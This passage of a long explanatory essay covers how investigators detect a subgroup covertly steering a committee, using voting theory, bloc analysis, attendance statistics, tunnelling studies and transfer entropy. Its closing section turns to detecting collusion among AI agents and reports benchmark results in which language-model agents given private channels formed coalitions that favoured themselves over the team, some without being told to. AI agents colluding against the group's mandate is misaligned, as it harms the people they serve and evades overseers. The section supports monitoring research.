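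A better voting rule wouldn't remove the problem. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which the two scholars it is named after published in 1973 and 1975, covers rules that choose a winner from voters' rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets it out, no such rule can satisfy all five of these conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule accepts every possible combination of complete and consistent rankings.
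- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no voter who always gets the option he ranks highest among those that can win.
- *Range.* At least three options can win.
- *Resoluteness.* The rule always picks exactly one winner.
- *Strategy-proofness.* No voter can ever get a result he prefers by submitting a false ranking.

A committee that satisfies the first four conditions will therefore sometimes give a member a reason to vote falsely. The theorem guarantees only that such situations exist, not that they are common. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) shows that, with three options, a random voter who submits a random false ranking has a non-negligible chance of getting a result they prefer to the one an honest vote would bring, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to one under which only two options can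 win.

A dictatorship is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by voting falsely, because the dictator gets what he wants by voting for it and nobody else's vote matters. Someone who treated false votes as the evidence of steering would therefore find the least evidence of it in a group that one person controls. Such a group also passes the test for behaving as one agent.

The theorem has exceptions, and one applies to the purchasing committee. With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, meaning that members can do no better than vote for the bidder they want to win. So strategic voting on a single contract can't explain V's expensive wins, though trading votes across several contracts could.

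Another exception applies when the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Choosing the median favourite is then strategy-proof. For example, in the invented country with three citizens, the one who wants the most pollution gains nothing by asking for even more, because the median doesn't move.

Adding chance to a voting rule only partly avoids this problem. Conitzer and Walsh describe a later theorem by Gibbard, which shows that a strategy-proof rule that uses chance must in effect pick at random among rules, each of which either ignores all voters but one or lets at most two options win. The random dictator rule from the pollution simulation is one such rule.

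Many voters who could gain from a false vote won't cast one, because they would need to know how the others will vote. The best false vote is also very hard to compute under some voting rules, though it is easy under others, including simple plurality.

Strategic voting can still do harm. A popular option may lose because everyone expects it to, and well-informed voters can use their votes more effectively than others. But some strategic voting looks harmless. For example, Ralph Nader supporters who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 American presidential election to keep George W. Bush out did prefer Gore to Bush.

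Voting usually requires a member to choose an option, not to reveal her ranking, so a false vote isn't necessarily covert even though it hides what she wants. The case for calling it covert is stronger when a group asks its members for honest judgments. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, imagines three party members who all believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions and want to make the party less likely to support cuts, so they vote that emissions don't cause warming, and the party ends up denying something that every member believes.

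Moen concludes that treating such a party as an agent doesn't help to explain what it does, and that an observer should look at the members instead. His example also shows that a false collective statement is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Each of the two had a reason to lie whatever the other did, so they didn't need a pact. The party would have rejected the cuts by two votes to one even if both had voted honestly.

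### Control of the agenda

A chair, like the presiding judge in the builder's case, may be able to choose the winner just by setting the order of the votes. Suppose a council of nine must build a school, a park or a clinic.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | School | Park | Clinic |
| Three | Park | Clinic | School |
| Three | Clinic | School | Park |

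The school beats the park, the park beats the clinic, and the clinic beats the school, each by six votes to three. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each member ranks the options consistently. Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

*Complexities of Majority Voting* defines an *agenda* as "a specified order in which the votes take place". Suppose the council votes between two of the options and then between the winner and the third. If everyone votes honestly, the option that enters last always wins.

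| First vote | Enters last | Winner if members vote honestly | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| School or park | Clinic | Clinic | Park |
| Park or clinic | School | School | Clinic |
| School or clinic | Park | Park | School |

The last column assumes that every member knows the others' rankings and thinks one step ahead. In the first row, if the school wins the first vote, it will lose to the clinic, whereas the park would beat the clinic. The first vote is therefore a choice between the clinic and the park. The three members who like the school best vote for the park, because they like the clinic least.

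A chair who wanted the clinic and put it last would therefore end up with the park, which may be the option she likes least. She can still get the clinic by putting the school last, so she keeps her power as long as she knows how the members will vote. The false votes in this example come from members resisting the chair, so an investigator who looked for false votes would accuse those members and overlook the chair.

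*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's choice of aircraft. The researchers belonged to the club, had their own preferences and were in a position to shape the agenda. Discussion had reduced the possibilities to a few hundred, and the club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. The researchers concluded that someone who controls only the agenda can sometimes control the decision, but they didn't know how often. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) adds that the effect is clear in experiments where members can hardly talk to one another. It may be weaker where they can talk freely, since they can then look ahead together.

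A proposer can have similar power when there is just one vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject, with a fall-back set by law if they reject it. Suppose the decisive voter would like to spend $5 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. She will accept up to $10 million if the fall-back is zero, but only up to $6 million if it is last year's $4 million. An official who wants a large budget can therefore get more when the fall-back is further below what the voter wants.

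None of this is steering as long as the rules let the official make the proposal and he doesn't hide his purpose. It becomes steering if, for example, he hides a cheaper plan that his mandate required him to present.

### Bargains

Members also influence one another by trading votes. Suppose the three members of a committee, Ann, Ben and Cal, each propose a project. Each project benefits its proposer by 3 and harms each of the other two by 2. Without vote trading, all three projects fail by two votes to one. If Ann and Ben agree to support each other's projects, both of those pass. Ann and Ben each gain 1 (3 − 2), Cal loses 4, and the committee as a whole loses 2.

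If the committee's mandate is to benefit its members as a whole, the bargain departs from that mandate. Whether the bargain is steering depends on the committee's rules and on whether Ann and Ben hid it. Legislators routinely trade votes, but in most courts a judge who traded a vote in one case for a vote in another would commit a serious wrong.

Committee members can trade votes without an explicit agreement. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had laboratory committees vote on a known series of proposals, one at a time. Members formed coalitions that favoured the early proposals, even when a chair had arranged the order to suit herself. They punished such chairs only weakly, because chairs returned support more often than other members did. So colleagues who keep backing a self-serving chair may expect something in return, and aren't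 necessarily her accomplices.

### Which baseline to use

To decide whether a group departed from its mandate, or would have acted otherwise, an investigator has to compare what it did with something.

The charter is the obvious place to start. It usually predates the dispute, and anyone can check a contract award against a rule such as "the cheapest adequate bid". A broad mandate, such as promoting public health, rules out much less. The charter may also be out of date, as when a charity founded to fight one disease takes up another with its members' approval. The subgroup may even have rewritten it, in which case the group's conduct will match it despite the steering. It is safer to use the version in force before the suspected influence began, and to check how later amendments passed.

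A second baseline is what the procedure would have produced without the subgroup. This measures the subgroup's influence, which the first condition requires, but doesn't show that the influence was improper. If a proposal passes by five votes to four, removing any two of its supporters reverses the result, so this measure alone would put every pair on the winning side under suspicion.

"Without the subgroup" is also unclear. If the three regular members are the only engineers on the purchasing committee, excluding them removes their knowledge of pumps along with any favouritism. The most informative comparison would keep the same members but remove whatever is improper, such as a payment from V. Investigators can rarely observe that, so they have to use substitutes or the period before the payments started.

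The council's votes have to take place in some order, so no result exists without an agenda, but a random order can serve as the baseline. If the council faced 20 such choices and members voted honestly, the chair's favourite would win about seven under random orders. The chance of its winning all 20 would be about 3 in 10 billion.

The third proposal is to ask what the members would accept if they knew everything relevant. This works well for expertise, since colleagues who hear an engineer's reasons will often agree with her. It also helps show whether secrecy mattered. If the other six members would still want V after learning that V was paying three of their colleagues, the secrecy may have changed nothing.

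However, the answers are hypothetical, and people who have just learned of a scandal may misjudge what they would have done. The judges in the builder's case also show that a majority of informed members can accept each reason for a decision while a majority still rejects the decision. Above all, members can agree among themselves to betray a mandate that protects other people. If every official in a safety agency is content to favour the industry, their consent doesn't excuse them. The investigator would have to ask the legislature that set the mandate, or the public that the agency serves, instead.

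The charter is the best guide to whether the result departed from the mandate. The best way to tell whether the subgroup made a difference is to compare the result with what would have happened without the improper influence. Asking what informed members would accept is more useful for checking whether anything important was hidden.

### The capture problem

Capture makes all of this harder. Imagine two agencies that license chemical plants, and that both approve almost every application. A legislature created the first to help the industry grow. It created the second to protect the people who live nearby, but officials loyal to the industry gradually took it over. The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

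1. An observer who relies on behaviour alone has to infer a group's goal from what the group does in the situations she can watch or arrange.
2. A fully captured group acts on the subgroup's goal in all those situations.
3. A group that simply has the same goal, with the same beliefs and abilities, acts in the same way.
4. So nothing the group does can tell her which of the two it is.

Every decision is equally probable under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule an observer who initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance of capture should still think so after seeing a thousand licences.

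The argument is valid, but its second premise is open to question because few captures are complete. For example, V's advantage in the purchasing committee nearly vanished when substitutes took the three seats, so the three members hadn't changed how the committee worked without them. A subgroup may also lose control of a decision that is too public or comes up too quickly for it to arrange the result.

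Replacing members is a weaker test if the subgroup chooses the replacements. Suppose the second agency's senior officials recruit only from chemical companies. The whole staff could change over ten years while the decisions stayed the same, and an investigator might conclude that the goal belongs to the agency rather than to any particular people. She would learn more from the decisions of officials whom someone else had appointed.

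If the second agency reliably promotes the industry, then that is its revealed goal, however it came to have it, so one response is that there is nothing left to discover. Moen instead holds that a group is not an agent if a dictator or a fixed subgroup governs it, because its attitudes are just those of the people in control. On either view, the two agencies will make the same decision about the next plant.

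They still differ in their history and in what they owe to other people. The second agency was meant to protect its neighbours, and somebody changed that purpose without following the required procedure. Evidence of this may survive in the founding statute, in decisions from before the change, in records of who appointed whom and who paid them, or in what officials wrote to one another while they still had colleagues to outmanoeuvre. Once those colleagues have left, the officials can run the agency openly by its own rules, and its current files may contain nothing irregular.

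## Finding a steering subgroup in votes, results and message records

People who steer a group seldom write down what they are doing, so an investigator usually has to start from records kept for other purposes, and each kind of record supports a different calculation. Minutes show who attended a meeting and perhaps how each member voted. Accounts show who made money, and mail servers record who wrote to whom and when.

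| Method | Data needed | Calculation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting power and blocs | The voting rule and each member's votes | How often a bloc is decisive, and how far members agree beyond chance | Taking agreement for coordination |
| Presence and replacement | Results and attendance | Difference between results with and without the subgroup | Ignoring why members attended |
| Who gains | Accounts and ownership | Whether money moves as the subgroup's interests predict | Overlooking an honest reason for the same pattern |
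| Timing of influence | Dated messages or decisions | Transfer entropy | Taking a common cause for influence |

### The power of a bloc

The purchasing committee needs five votes out of nine. If three members always vote together and the other six each toss a coin, the bloc decides the result whenever two, three or four of the others vote for V, because V then wins with the bloc's support and loses without it. This happens in 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 of the 64 ways the six coins can fall, or 78 per cent of the time. If the other eight members all toss coins, a single member is decisive only when they split four to four, which happens in 70 cases out of 256, or 27 per cent.

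This is the Banzhaf measure of voting power, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965. It is the fraction of the other members' possible vote combinations in which one voter, or one bloc, could change the result. A common variant divides each voter's fraction by the total for all voters, so the results add up to one. When three members form a bloc, the power of each of the other six falls from 27 to 16 per cent, although each still has one vote.

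Votes and power can differ even more than this. Banzhaf described a county board in New York where six members held 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 votes to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a measure together, so the other three could never change a result. Banzhaf had misunderstood the board's actual rules, but his arithmetic is right for the rules he described.

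A small bloc can be powerful in a large group. If 101 members vote by tossing coins, each member is decisive about 8 per cent of the time, but if eleven of them vote together instead, the bloc is decisive about 75 per cent of the time.

The measure treats votes as independent coin tosses, but real votes are rarely independent. If the other six members of the purchasing committee always agreed, they would decide everything and the bloc of three would have no power. Lee, Broedersz and Bialek (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court*, studied 895 votes that the same nine justices cast between 1994 and 2004. If the justices had voted independently, they would have been unanimous about 1 per cent of the time, and five-to-four splits would have been the most common result. In fact, unanimous votes were twice as common as five-to-four splits.

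The calculation can still help with the committee's record. V won one of 20 contracts when substitutes sat in the three seats and V was more expensive. Nine members who each had a 25 per cent chance of voting for V would give about that result. If three members voted solidly for V and the other six stayed at 25 per cent, V would win about nine contracts in 20. It won 15 with the three regular members present, so the other six may have voted for V more readily when those three attended, perhaps because they heard a good argument or a misleading one. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single win and assumes that the members voted independently.

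### Finding blocs in voting records

The committee's record contains no individual votes. When a record does include them, an investigator can look for blocs by comparing the votes of every pair of members. *Coalition Structure and Polarization in Parliamentary Voting Networks* (2026) does this for the Italian parliament. It gives each pair a distance between 0 and 1, based on all the votes they took part in, and ranks the members of a group by how closely they follow the group's decisions.

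Plain agreement can be misleading. Two members who each vote yes 80 per cent of the time, without regard to each other, will agree on 68 per cent of votes. *Cohesion and Coalition Formation in the European Parliament* (2016) therefore uses a measure called Alpha, which corrects for chance:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for systematic disagreement. The two members would disagree on 32 per cent of votes by chance. If they disagree on 16 per cent, their Alpha is 0.5.

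Divided votes are the most useful for finding a steering subgroup. According to *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012), unanimous and eight-to-one decisions carry no information about which justices consistently vote together. In an eight-to-one decision, the dissenter votes with no one else.

An investigator can identify voting blocs and then check whether each had the power to change results. *Mining and Analyzing the Italian Parliament* (2015) describes earlier research on the United States Senate that grouped senators into blocs by how well one senator's votes predicted another's. The researchers then listed the votes on which a bloc could have changed the result by behaving differently, which a single senator could rarely have done.

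Agreement rates can also overstate how closely two members are aligned. Lee and colleagues found that every pair of justices agreed more often than chance, including ideological opposites. They then fitted the least structured model that reproduced how often each pair agreed. In this model, with the other seven votes held fixed, some justices were less likely to vote a given way if a particular colleague did. These pairs still agreed often overall because of the court's general tendency towards consensus.

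The model grouped nearly all of the 512 possible voting patterns around three types of result: unanimity, a five-to-four split along ideological lines, and a dissent by Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas from the other seven. Someone who looked only for a left wing and a right wing would have missed that pair. *Strong consensus on US Supreme Court spans a century* (2017) extends the approach to 36 justices who served between 1946 and 2016, and finds many dissenting blocs that don't fit on a single line from left to right.

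A justice near the middle of the court will often be on the winning side without leading anyone, so the justice whose vote best predicts the result may not be the leader. The best predictors were the votes of Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy, which each carried 0.55 bits of information about the majority's decision, compared with 0.14 for John Paul Stevens. (One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) Lee and colleagues show that several apparently different measures of influence are the same in their model, and that none isolates one justice's direct effect. They propose another measure, which estimates how the majority would respond if a justice signalled a leaning without changing his or her own average vote. Chief Justice William Rehnquist ranks third of nine by how well his votes predict the result, but sixth on this measure.

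### Why agreement is not coordination

People who respond to the same facts will agree even if they never speak. Suppose two members each vote for V on 95 per cent of the contracts where V is cheaper and on 10 per cent of those where it is more expensive. If the two kinds of contract are equally common, the members agree on 86 per cent of them, and their Alpha is about 0.72. Within each kind, they agree no more often than chance would predict, so Alpha is zero there, and price accounts for all their agreement beyond chance.

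An investigator should therefore measure agreement among similar decisions. Even then, two members may agree because they trained at the same college or sincerely dislike the rival's product. Votes that make sense only as part of a trade are better evidence. For example, a member might vote against her own department one week, and a colleague might vote against his the next. The investigator would still need evidence that the two hid the trade.

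*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) measures how widely power is spread in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. It defines a bloc as voters whose interests are aligned, so voters who take a bribe join the briber's bloc. This is a reasonable way to describe who has power, but an investigator must know about the bribe to assign the voters correctly.

The absence of a visible bloc doesn't rule out steering either, because a coalition with votes to spare can let some of its members vote the other way. For example, if three members need two votes besides their own for V and can count on four, they can take turns opposing it.

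### Presence and replacement

The committee's record does show what happened with and without the three regular members. V won 15 of 20 contracts in their presence and one of 20 with substitutes, though it was more expensive every time. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction. Imagine 40 cards, one for each contract, with 16 marked as wins for V. If someone deals 20 cards at random to the trio, the probability that at least 15 of them are marked is

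[C(20, 15) × C(20, 1) + C(20, 16)] / C(40, 16) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

This figure is too small if the investigator found the trio by searching the data. Nine members form 84 possible trios, and in a large enough search some innocent trio will look suspicious by chance. A cautious correction multiplies the probability by the number of comparisons, here 84, which gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴. If she would have reported a subgroup of any size, she should multiply by 510 instead, which gives about 0.003. She should also count other suppliers she might have found suspicious. People rarely remember every pattern they would have reported, so it's safer to split the record, as with the price limit, and test the trio on contracts that weren't used to choose it.

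The comparison of goals can also include a rule that depends on whether the trio sits. The rule "choose V if the trio sits, otherwise choose the cheapest" correctly predicts 15 of the trio's contracts and 19 of the substitutes', or 34 of the 40. "Choose the cheapest" correctly predicts 24. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the ten extra correct predictions make the record 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion, times as probable under the new rule. At 20 per cent, the ratio is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

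If the investigator averages over all error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, the ratio is about 16,000. She should also allow for having chosen this trio after seeing the results. If she divides her initial belief in such a rule equally among the 84 trios, the ratio for this trio falls to about 195. The rule is still a much better account than "choose the cheapest", though it fails on five of the trio's 20 contracts.

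None of these corrections deals with the reasons for attendance. The trio might have come for technical equipment and sent substitutes for routine supplies. Suppose V's technical products were worth their higher price and its routine ones were not, so that the committee always bought the first and never the second:

| | Technical contracts won by V | Routine contracts won by V |
|---|---|---|
| Trio present | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
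| Substitutes present | 1 of 1 | 0 of 19 |

V again wins 15 of 20 with the trio and one of 20 without it. Fisher's test gives the same tiny probability, and the rule about the trio gets the same high score. Yet the trio makes no difference to any contract. An investigator who knew each contract's type could compare contracts of the same type, but she can't adjust for types that nobody recorded.

Attendance may depend on the expected result. If the three members stayed away when they knew V would lose, their record would overstate their influence. V's managers might also learn who was going to attend and submit their expensive bids on days when the three would be there. That would be suspicious, but it would not show how much difference the three made.

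The number of meetings matters too. Suppose the committee decided all 40 contracts at eight meetings, four with the trio and four without it. Contracts from the same meeting share a mood, agenda and budget, so they are not 40 separate pieces of evidence. If V did well at all four of the trio's meetings and badly at the other four, the chance of a split that clean would be 1 in 70, which would not count as evidence after a correction for 84 trios.

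We also can't tell from this record whether all three members matter, because they attended and missed the same meetings. One of them may have done all the steering. Replacing members one at a time could miss allies who back one another up. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, met the same problem in simulations of robots and pedestrians. They measured how many moves each agent took away from another, compared with standing still. In one scene, a robot and a pedestrian both blocked the same two moves of a third agent, so stopping either one freed no moves, but stopping both freed two. They therefore repeat the comparison for groups of agents, starting with single agents and adding larger groups only where they have a further effect.

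### Following the money

Attendance can show that a subgroup affects a result, but not that the result serves the subgroup's goal. To check that, an investigator can ask who gains. The answer is weak evidence by itself, because nearly every decision benefits someone who had nothing to do with it. It is stronger if the gains and losses follow a detailed pattern that the subgroup's interests predict and an innocent explanation does not.

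Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002), in *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, applied this idea to business groups in India. *Tunnelling* means moving profits from one company to another at the expense of the first company's minority shareholders. A family can control several companies while being entitled to very different shares of their profits. Suppose it receives 10 per cent of company L's profits and 50 per cent of company H's. If L earns an extra 100 rupees, the family's share is 10. If L instead passes the money to H, for example by lending to it at too low an interest rate, the family's share is 50 and L's other shareholders lose 90. A family that does this covertly is steering L, since L's mandated goal is to earn profits for all its shareholders.

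There were already many suspicious stories. One company, Kalyani Steels, had put more than two-thirds of its net worth into other companies in its group and earned less than 1 per cent on it. But a poor investment may just be a mistake. The three economists therefore looked at what happened after changes that the families could not control, such as a boom in one industry. Tunnelling would lead to five results:

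1. A group company keeps less of a boom in its own industry than an independent company does.
2. The shortfall is larger if the family has a small share of the company's profits.
3. A group company also gains from booms that affect other companies in its group.
4. It gains more from booms at companies where the family's share is small.
5. Companies where the family's share is small gain less from booms elsewhere in the group.

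For each company, the economists multiplied its assets by the average return of other companies in its industry, which gave the profit it should have earned. They then compared this with the profit it reported, using the regression

profit = *a* + *b* × predicted + *c* × group × predicted + controls

Here "group" is 1 for a company in a business group and 0 for an independent one. The controls include the company's size, its fixed characteristics and the year. The data contained about 18,600 yearly reports for 1989 to 1999, of which 7,521 came from group companies.

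The estimates were 1.05 for *b* and −0.30 for *c*. So when industry results predicted an extra rupee of profit, an independent company reported about 1.05 rupees and a group company about 0.75. The directors' share of a company served as a rough measure of the family's share. For each additional percentage point, a group company kept about 0.03 rupee more. The highest and lowest shares within a group differed by 15 points on average, so the company with the highest share kept about 0.45 rupee more than the one with the lowest.

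Bertrand and colleagues estimate that 61 per cent of the missing money reappeared elsewhere in the group. An average group company gained only 0.011 rupee for each rupee of predicted profit at its sister companies, but these gains add up because the average group had about 15 companies. The gains came from companies where the directors owned relatively little, as expected under tunnelling. The evidence for the fifth result was weaker. Companies with the highest directors' shares gained 0.020 rupee and the others 0.012, a difference that could be due to chance.

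Bertrand and colleagues found that money flowed mainly towards the companies in which directors owned the most. A group whose members insure one another would also share profits, but its money should flow in both directions. The shortfall in profits was in non-operating items, including interest, bad debts and unusual items. They found none in operating profits, which they calculated as sales minus materials, energy and wages.

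The measure of ownership was crude because it counted shares that directors held directly but not those they held through other companies. Bertrand and colleagues argue that such errors should usually make tunnelling harder to detect rather than create false evidence of it.

### The challenge to the Indian results

Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, dispute both the statistics and the explanation. The database that Bertrand and colleagues used had left out companies that later failed, and many companies had not reported their ownership. The newer version restored the failed companies and had more than 47,000 observations for the same years. Siegel and Choudhury reproduced the shortfall at group companies, but it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the fact that a company's results in different years are related and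 that profits vary more among some companies than others.

Siegel and Choudhury also propose an honest reason for the shortfall. Group companies more often made complex products, while independent companies more often resold finished goods. When demand rises, a manufacturer has to pay for more energy, repairs and advertising, so it keeps less of the extra revenue. Group companies paid two-thirds more excise tax as a share of sales, which suggests they did more manufacturing. When Siegel and Choudhury added energy costs back to profits in their fullest model, the difference between the two kinds of company lost statistical significance there too.

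Siegel and Choudhury give what they call an illustrative example of two coal companies in West Bengal, one independent and one belonging to a group. In 2004 the independent company earned 47 per cent of its sales as profit before interest, tax and depreciation, and the group company earned 4 per cent. The group company spent about 7 per cent of its sales on energy, while the independent company spent almost nothing. This difference helps explain the group company's lower profit, but it accounts for only about a sixth of that year's gap.

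Energy costs also fit the original results poorly, since Bertrand and colleagues had already subtracted them from operating profits and found no shortfall there. Repairs and advertising fit better, because they would fall into the rest of the accounts, where the shortfall did appear. Siegel and Choudhury's challenge deals most fully with the first of the five predictions. For the others, they report that the surviving ownership data gave materially different results, but stress that these data have severe gaps.

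A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove there was no tunnelling, and Siegel and Choudhury accept that a minority of companies expropriated their shareholders. But the dispute makes it unsafe to conclude that Indian business groups generally did so. It also shows that comparing a suspect with its peers depends on choosing peers who do the same kind of work.

Later researchers have looked more directly at deals between companies and the people who control them. *Tunneling and propping* (2020) uses these related-party transactions to detect both tunnelling and propping (moving money into a company to support it). A similarly direct test for the purchasing committee would look for payments from V to the three members. If the payments rose with the value of the contracts V won when the three were present, but not with the value of those it won when they were absent, that would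 be much stronger evidence than V's profits alone.

### Who influenced whom

Message records may show how a subgroup moved the others. A common way to analyse them is *transfer entropy*, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. It measures how much one member's past behaviour helps to predict another's next act, beyond what the second member's own past already reveals:

T(X→Y) = H(Y now | Y's past) − H(Y now | Y's past and X's past)

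H is the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. If the treasurer is equally likely to vote for V or not, her vote has one bit of uncertainty. If she always copies the secretary's vote from the day before, knowing his past votes removes all of that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from him to her is one bit.

The same number can appear when the secretary has no influence on the treasurer. Suppose a trade newsletter rates V's products as good or bad each day, unpredictably. The secretary reads it on the day it appears, and the treasurer reads it a day later. Each sends a message that repeats the rating.

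| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Secretary | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Treasurer | | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

The treasurer's message always matches the secretary's message from the previous day, and her own earlier messages don't help to predict her next one. The transfer entropy from him to her is again one bit, although neither has read the other's messages. If he misreported a random tenth of the ratings, the transfer entropy would still be 0.53 bits.

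A conditional version of the measure, *causation entropy*, takes a third series into account. Once the investigator includes the newsletter's past, the secretary's messages add no information and the result falls to zero. The same correction can remove indirect influence, as when the secretary persuades the chair and the chair persuades the treasurer. But it works only for recorded causes, so an investigator using mail server records can't correct for a conversation in the corridor.

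*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) raises a deeper objection. Suppose the secretary tosses a coin every day, and the treasurer reverses her position after heads and keeps it after tails. Neither his tosses nor her past positions help to predict her next position on their own, but together they predict it perfectly. The transfer entropy from him to her is one bit, which suggests that he passed her one bit of information. But looking at his past first and hers second would assign the same bit to her. The information comes from the combination, so it is wrong to credit either of them alone.

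In this example he does influence her, so an investigator who suspected him would be roughly right. A second example is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a coalition. Two members each toss a coin, and the next day a third votes for V if the coins differ and for the rival if they match. Together the two coins completely determine the third member's vote, but neither coin alone helps to predict it, so the transfer entropy from each of the first two members is zero. Any search that examined members only in pairs would therefore miss two conspirators who used such a code to instruct a colleague.

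Causation entropy does detect this influence, but it assigns one full bit to each of the first two members, although the vote contains only one bit. James and colleagues trace both problems to conditioning. Taking one member's past into account removes information that both members provide, but it also adds information that only the two together provide. They conclude that networks with arrows between pairs of members can fail to show influence that involves three or more.

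Researchers have since tried to separate the two parts. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) compares transfer entropy with intrinsic transfer entropy, a later measure that leaves out effects of the combination. If the two measures are equal, there are no such effects. If they differ greatly, an investigator has reason to examine members together.

Two practical problems would remain even with a perfect measure. The first is that a committee's records are usually too short. If an investigator tracks yes-or-no messages from two members over the last ten days, there are about a million possible histories, and most will never occur in her data. She can use shorter histories, but then she may miss slow persuasion. The second is that anticipation can make influence appear to run backwards. An assistant who drafts what he expects his director to want will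 always write before she does, so his messages will seem to influence hers even though she is influencing him.

### The order of the tests and planned rotation

If individual votes are available, it makes sense to start with them because they can narrow hundreds of possible subgroups to a few. Attendance records can then show whether results change when a suspected bloc is absent. Ownership and payments come next because they help distinguish a self-serving bloc from a well-informed one. Message records are best left until last, when the investigator knows which people and weeks to examine. Searching thousands of messages without a specific question will almost certainly turn up some pattern, and intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong.

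The order should change if a complaint names the suspects at the outset. An investigator who hears from an outsider that V pays these three members can check attendance first, and she needn't correct for the 84 possible trios because she didn't search through them to find this one.

While the committee is still at work, its employer can learn more from an experiment than from past records. Before each meeting, someone outside the committee could draw lots to decide whether the three regular members or substitutes will sit. Bidders should submit sealed bids before the draw, so that V can't time its expensive offers. If the trio had merely attended the technical meetings, as in the invented table, V would do about as well with either group, because the draw would give both a similar mix of technical and routine contracts.

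Suppose the employer did this for 20 meetings, each with one contract on which V was more expensive, and the trio sat at ten of them. If V won seven contracts with the trio present and one without it, a random draw alone would produce a gap that large about 1 time in 100. This is better evidence of influence than the far more striking 5 in a million from the old record, because other differences between the meetings could have explained the old result. With the draw, those differences could produce the gap only by chance, and the 1 in 100 already allows for that.

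The draw could also place each of the three members separately, producing eight combinations of presence and absence. With enough meetings, an investigator could learn whether one member is responsible or whether two must both be present. This matters because James and colleagues suspect that even measures based on removing parts of a system can confuse the effects of pairs with those of larger groups.

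Rotation, like any comparison with and without a subgroup, can't show that the subgroup's influence is improper. The employer should choose substitutes who know as much about the products as the trio does. Even then, a small difference would not clear the trio, because they might behave well during the trial or persuade colleagues before the meeting.

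## Detecting collusion among AI agents

The purchasing committee's employer has to draw lots and wait for enough meetings to find out whether the three regular members make a difference. A developer with the same suspicion about a team of AI agents can run one case many times, replacing an agent, closing a message channel or changing one instruction. She can log every message that passes through the channels she controls. If the models run on her own machines, she can also record their *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes and generates text.

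Researchers who test detectors usually plant the colluders themselves, so they know which agents are colluding and can count a detector's mistakes. Investigators of human committees can rarely do this. But a detector may learn to recognise how the researchers planted the colluders rather than how colluders behave.

### The group's loss and the coalition's gain

One way to look for collusion is to compare a group's results with its results in normal operation. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated teams whose mandated goal is a formula. In one simulation, agents divide up software tasks. The formula adds points when they finish tasks, especially urgent ones, and deducts points when an agent takes a task that doesn't suit its skills or when two agents claim the same task.

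Let F be the mandated objective and x₀ the outcome of normal operation. Let *s* stand for the choices of a coalition and *r* for those of everyone else. The coalition is Δ-collusive if

F(x₀) − F(*s*, *r*) ≥ Δ

where Δ is a positive number. If a team normally scores 90 but scores 78 when two members follow a plan of their own, the loss is 12, and the pair is Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 12. In theory x₀ is the best possible outcome. Real teams seldom reach it, so Nakamura and colleagues take x₀ to be what the team produces under the same procedure without collusion. Otherwise ordinary clumsiness would count as collusion.

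The formula measures how far the group departed from its mandate but doesn't show whose goal the departure served. Two agents that misread the task list could cause the same loss. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculate each agent's *regret*, the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members. Suppose the two members have regrets of 0 and 1, and the other four agents have regrets of 1, 2, 2 and 3. The coalition advantage is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so on average the members came closer than the others to the best reward available to them.

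The two measures can give different results. In a hospital simulation, some coalitions had instructions to favour themselves without lowering the team's total. Those that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually gained an advantage, while the team's overall loss stayed about the same as for honest teams. An investigator who looked only at the loss would have missed these coalitions. They count as steering the team only if its mandate includes fair treatment, as with the secret bloc that breaks every tie in V's favour.

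### Collusion on paper

Nakamura and colleagues used these measures on nineteen language models. They gave two randomly chosen agents in each team a private channel, without hinting that they should collude, and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. In another condition, they also told the pair to maximise its joint reward. A separate language model read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

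| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained more advantage than without the channel | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

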